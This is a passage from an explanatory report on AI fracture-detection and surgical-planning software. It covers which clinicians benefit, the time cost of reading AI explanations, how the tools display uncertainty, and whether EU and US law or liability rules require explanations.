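Novices usually gain more from AI because they make more mistakes that it can correct. In one study Yapıcı describes, AI raised radiology trainees' AUC for arm fractures in children and young adults from 0.77 to 0.88, and paediatric trainees' from 0.71 to 0.84, while specialists improved little. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that software often outperforms non-specialists and approaches experts in some settings.

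The Milan orthopaedists had little room to improve. They had 5 to 30 years' experience and worked at a specialist hospital, where about one patient in 860 had a missed fracture before AI was introduced. The British trial protocol cites estimates that emergency clinicians in England miss a fracture on 3.7% to 8.7% of X-rays. These figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the same software could help more in an ordinary emergency department.

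Experience also affects who is likely to be right when the clinician and the software disagree. Suppose a tool answers 92% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a trainee 80% and a specialist 96%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 films, they would disagree as follows:

| Reader | Reader wrong, AI right | Reader right, AI wrong | Share of disagreements in which AI is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
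| Trainee | 184 | 64 | 74% |
| Specialist | 37 | 77 | 32% |

A trainee who always accepted the AI's answer would get 120 more films right, while a specialist who did the same would get 40 more wrong. In practice, trainees would gain less, because films that are hard for people are often hard for the software too. AI can do worse than trainees on difficult cases. Yapıcı cites a study in which software mismeasured the angle of extreme spinal curves by 6.5° on average, compared with 3.6° for trainees.

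The trainee in this example benefits without any explanation. An explanation could help with the 64 films the AI gets wrong, but trainees are the least able to judge whether the sign it describes is there. In the experiments described earlier, less experienced doctors gained less from contrasting heatmaps, and students lost more accuracy than qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong. A trainee may benefit more from clear instructions on what to do when they disagree with the AI, such as taking another view or calling a senior colleague.

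Explanations may be most useful to specialists, even though they gain least from the software overall. When the AI disagrees with a specialist, it is usually wrong, so the specialist will sensibly tend to dismiss its objections and will then miss the 37 films on which it is right. If the software named a sign and marked its position on the film, the specialist could check it in seconds.

### Twenty seconds a film

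Suppose an explanation takes 20 seconds to read and a clinician reads 60 films in a shift. Reading every explanation would take 20 minutes, about 4% of an eight-hour shift. Deffaa and colleagues cite an estimate that AI saves 6.3 seconds per film, or 6.3 minutes over the shift. Reading about 19 explanations would therefore use up all the time the software saved.

Reading fewer explanations reduces the cost considerably. The Danish software flagged a fracture on 23.3% of X-rays once it was running around the clock, and the Budapest radiologists disagreed with the AI on 12.6% of readings. Applied to 60 films, these rates give:

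| When the clinician reads the explanation | Films | Added time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every film | 60 | 20 minutes |
| Every film that the AI flags | 14 | Under 5 minutes |
| Every film on which they disagree | 8 | Under 3 minutes |

Time for reading AI explanations is best spent on films where the clinician and the AI disagree, because only then can the AI overturn a correct diagnosis. At the rate Ziegner and colleagues found, the AI would overturn a correct diagnosis about once in 60 films. If explanations prevented half of these mistakes, reading the explanation for every film would take about 44 minutes per mistake prevented. Reading explanations only for the eight films in every 60 where the two disagree would prevent just as many mistakes and take about 6 minutes for each.

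Whether an explanation is worth the surgeon's time also depends on the consequences of a mistake. If the AI reports a hip fracture that the surgeon can't see, it is well worth spending 20 seconds on a reason that might settle whether the patient needs a scan. That time is harder to justify for a possible crack in a small toe if the treatment would be the same either way.

Showing explanations only when the clinician and the AI disagree would require clinicians to enter their own diagnoses. At five seconds a film, this would add another five minutes to a shift. A simpler design would show the explanation only when the clinician presses a button. The Dutch clinicians had little time to read, so they wanted a short summary first and more detail on request. They were divided over pop-up warnings, which some thought colleagues would stop reading. However, a clinician who wrongly agrees with the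 AI would have no reason to press the button.

An extra 20 seconds would hardly matter to an individual patient, since the children in the live Leipzig study typically spent more than two hours in the department. But it would take up the clinician's attention, which is scarce on a busy shift.

### Showing doubt

A sign of uncertainty takes much less time to read than an explanation. BoneView draws a solid box around findings that score at least 90% and a dotted box around those that score between 50% and 90%. Below 50%, it reports the film as negative. RBfracture puts a question mark beside low-confidence findings. The dotted box and the question mark suggest which findings need a closer look.

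Ziegner and colleagues found that the question mark accompanied 90% of false alarms, which is some evidence that it is informative. How a clinician should respond to it depends on how many real fractures also had one, which they don't report. The software raised about 200 false alarms and found 876 fractures. If a fifth of those fractures had a question mark, about half of the findings with one would be real. If half of them did, about 71% would be. In both cases, a box without a question mark would be right at least 95% of the time, so the clinician could rely on it with little further thought.

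The trainees were usually unsure of the diagnoses that AI led them to change, with average confidence ratings between 1.4 and 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When the change was for the worse, two of the three trainees became significantly less confident. A trainee who feels less sure after accepting the software's answer has a good reason to ask a colleague.

None of these studies compared the same software with and without a doubtful category, so they can't show that the category improves decisions. Gurabi and colleagues and Ziegner and colleagues both counted doubtful findings as positive when they measured accuracy. The category may also create work. In Milan, three patients had to return for more X-ray views after the software was introduced, compared with none before. Albano and colleagues link these recalls to suspicious findings the AI had highlighted, but the difference could easily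 be due to chance.

AI tools should also indicate uncertainty when they report a negative result. In the Danish survey, 54 of the 56 respondents felt more confident when the software detected a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it found nothing. Jul and colleagues were surprised, because developers usually design these tools to avoid missing fractures. One possible reason is that clinicians can check the area marked by a red box but have no specific area to check after a negative result.

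The clinicians' caution is reasonable when they already suspect a fracture. At the pooled accuracy given earlier for commercial products, a negative result lowers a 20% chance of a fracture to about 2%, but an 80% chance only to about 26%. Accuracy also varies by injury. Ziegner and colleagues found that RBfracture detected only 17 of the 25 fractures in a separate set of injuries to the radial condyle, at the elbow. A child with a swollen, tender elbow and a negative result may still need another view or a senior opinion.

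BoneView's categories hide some of this uncertainty. The software labels a film negative whether it scores 1% or 49%, which is just below the threshold for a possible fracture. With a separate label for films just below the threshold, clinicians would know which negative results to check again.

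## Whether law and liability require an explanation

If the law required surgical AI to explain its outputs, companies would have to supply explanations whether or not they helped clinicians. Neither Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, nor Article 13 of the EU's AI Act clearly requires this of software that advises a surgeon. Longo and colleagues believe that European law already requires explanations, and write that both articles call for "technically implemented explainability, not merely narrative descriptions".

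### Decisions left to software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An operation affects a patient that significantly, but Article 22 doesn't normally apply when a surgeon examines the patient, weighs the software's advice and then decides, because the decision isn't based solely on automated processing. Blackman and Veerapen find that many arguments for explainability confuse using an opaque tool with letting the tool decide.

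The surgeon has to take a real part in the decision. Article 22 would apply if a hospital's software calculated the risk of complications for everyone referred for a knee replacement and automatically refused patients whose risk was above 10%. Because the software uses health data, the hospital would also need each patient's explicit consent or a law allowing the practice. Article 22 would probably still apply if a surgeon signed every refusal without opening the patient's file. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A risk score that surgeons always follow might count as a decision for the same reason.

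Article 22 lets the patient ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. It doesn't mention explanations, but a non-binding introductory passage of the GDPR does. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In 2025 the court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the hospital could tell a refused patient that her predicted risk would have been under 10% with a body mass index of 34 instead of 41. Privacy law can therefore require reasons for an individual output, but mainly when software has in effect made the decision.

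### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Annex III lists particular uses, such as triage of emergency patients. Most surgical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), from the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that the 2026 revision of the Act left this classification in place.

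Under Article 13, the company that provides the system must make the system's operation transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A company whose software produces heatmaps would have to document them, but this clause doesn't require other companies to add them.

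A surgeon can usefully interpret "distal radius fracture, 0.87" without knowing the reasons for it if the instructions say how often findings with that score are correct. Longo and colleagues could reply that nobody can interpret an output appropriately without knowing the reasons for it, and Article 13 can be read that way. Elsewhere in their guide, however, they describe the article as requiring documentation that helps clinicians interpret outputs, which is closer to its text.

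Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require a particular kind. A persuasive heatmap could even undermine this oversight, since clinicians in several of the experiments described earlier followed wrong advice just as readily when it came with an explanation. Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

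Only Article 86 creates an express right to an explanation. People who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. However, the right covers only the uses in Annex III, so it doesn't apply to a fracture tool or implant planner that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

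If triage software placed a patient at the back of the queue in an emergency department, she could use Article 86 to ask the hospital for an explanation. The hospital might answer that the software gave her a low priority based on her age, pulse and reported pain, and that a nurse reviewed the result and agreed. This would describe the AI's role and the hospital's decision, but not how the model combined the three facts.

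### When the European duties begin

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and those for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers delayed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

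A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A fracture tool launched in early 2028 could therefore stay on the market without meeting Article 13, but a major redesign in 2029 would bring it under the new rules. The original Act also set a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may matter to companies that supply public hospitals.

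The European Commission may reduce the AI Act's duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where medical device law and similar laws already give equal or better protection, so that companies need not also meet parts of the Act. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, among others.

A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving medical devices to another section of Annex I and making device law the main framework for their AI, as Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to products in that section. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's wider reform of device law. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara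 votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

For now, companies selling surgical AI in the EU must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which requires instructions for use and clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, but not reasons for each output.

### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. A law passed in 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

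- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

In the United States, being open to review can help software avoid device regulation, but a device does not have to be reviewable to be sold. An opaque fracture tool can reach the market through the FDA's usual device routes.

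Image software can't use this exemption, however well it explains itself. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats even measuring a structure on an image as analysis. The dividing line is the type of input. Software may use a radiologist's written report, because that is the kind of information clinicians exchange when they discuss a patient, but it may not analyse the X-ray itself. This produces some fine distinctions:

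| Software | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights abnormalities on an image | Device | Analyses an image |
| Builds 3D models from scans to plan orthopaedic surgery | Device | Analyses images and directs treatment |
| Lists follow-up options based on a radiologist's report of low bone density | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis | Uses a written report |
| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Only one option is clinically appropriate |
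| Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Device | May need immediate action |

To meet the review condition, the FDA mostly recommends documentation. Companies should identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. They should also describe the data so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their patients. The FDA accepts that the method may be machine learning. The software should also provide relevant information about the individual patient and point out problems such as missing data.

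One of the FDA's examples comes close to requiring reasons for each output. A hypothetical program reads patients' records and suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it fails the review condition because they have not adequately disclosed its inputs or given enough detail about their data, and because clinicians can't see which key variables influenced a recommendation. A list of SHAP values might fix the last problem. The FDA says that some companies may need to test whether users can understand the basis of a recommendation, but an unfaithful list could pass such a test. The guidance is not binding, and companies may meet the condition in other ways.

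Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the review condition because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. The agency also says that automation bias increases under time pressure. Many tools for emergency departments would therefore count as devices even if they don't analyse images.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the 2022 version treated software as a device if it offered a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include estimates of complications and death after a lung transplant. A similar calculator for hip replacement that uses only patients' records would seem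 to qualify too. More software may therefore reach surgeons without FDA review, which would make surgeons' own checks more important.

### Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence generally has to show that the surgeon failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm. A court considers what a reasonable surgeon would have done with the information available at the time, so whether the AI was right does not alone decide the case.

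Suppose a surgeon follows software's plan for a knee replacement, the implant is too large, and the patient needs a second operation. If the screen clearly showed the implant hanging over the edge of the bone, the surgeon would struggle to defend the decision, whether or not the software had explained the size. If the mistake came from a prediction that no surgeon could have checked, the defence would be stronger, especially if studies had shown the software to be reliable for such patients.

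Suppose the software correctly reports the hip fracture in the elderly woman described earlier, but the surgeon sees nothing on the film and sends her home, where the bone slips. Her lawyer could argue that any reasonable surgeon would have ordered a scan because of the alarm alone, so the lack of an explanation would be a poor defence.

An explanation could help either the patient or the surgeon. The patient's case would be stronger if the software had highlighted a break in the fine lines of the bone and the surgeon had not looked there. If it had highlighted what was plainly a fold of skin, the surgeon would have had a better reason to dismiss the alarm, even though there was a fracture. Blackman and Veerapen compare AI advice with clinical guidelines and reject the claim that using an opaque tool is a failure of due diligence.

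Legal scholars have argued that following unusual AI advice increases a physician's risk of liability, which would discourage the use of AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice had a lower risk of being judged liable than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the risk.

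According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), American experiments suggest that lay jurors are more likely to hold a physician liable if the physician rejected an AI recommendation. Their own randomised trial, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, examines legal systems where court-appointed experts determine liability. As the title indicates, they conclude that following AI advice can reduce a physician's liability.

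If so, surgeons who avoid AI advice for fear of being sued may have misjudged the risk. But the same finding could encourage them to accept advice they doubt, which would worsen automation bias. Participants in the 2021 experiment also read a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case.

The 2021 experiment varied the advice and the physician's response, but not whether the AI explained that advice, so it can't show whether an explanation would change a verdict. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants that the software had displayed reasons for its advice. With 2,000 participants, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points in the share who found the physician liable.

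Opacity may matter more in claims against manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if the patient shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption by proving otherwise. This gives manufacturers a reason to make sure they can investigate and explain their software's errors, but it doesn't require them to explain each output to surgeons.

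### What the law requires now

The law mainly requires evidence and documentation for software that advises a surgeon. In the EU, specific duties on human oversight are due to follow. Reasons for individual results are a legal matter only in narrower circumstances:

| Situation | Main requirement | Reasons for individual results? |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture or planning software in the EU today | Clinical evidence and instructions for use | No |
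| New models of such software from August 2028, if the law stays as it is | Fuller documentation, and a design that lets clinicians oversee and override the software | Not expressly |
| EU hospital that lets software decide alone | A person must review the decision if the patient asks | Yes, if the patient asks |
| Fracture or planning software in the United States | FDA rules for devices | No general requirement |
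| American software that uses patient records and seeks exemption | Clinicians must be able to review the basis of its advice | The FDA expects clinicians to be able to see the key variables |
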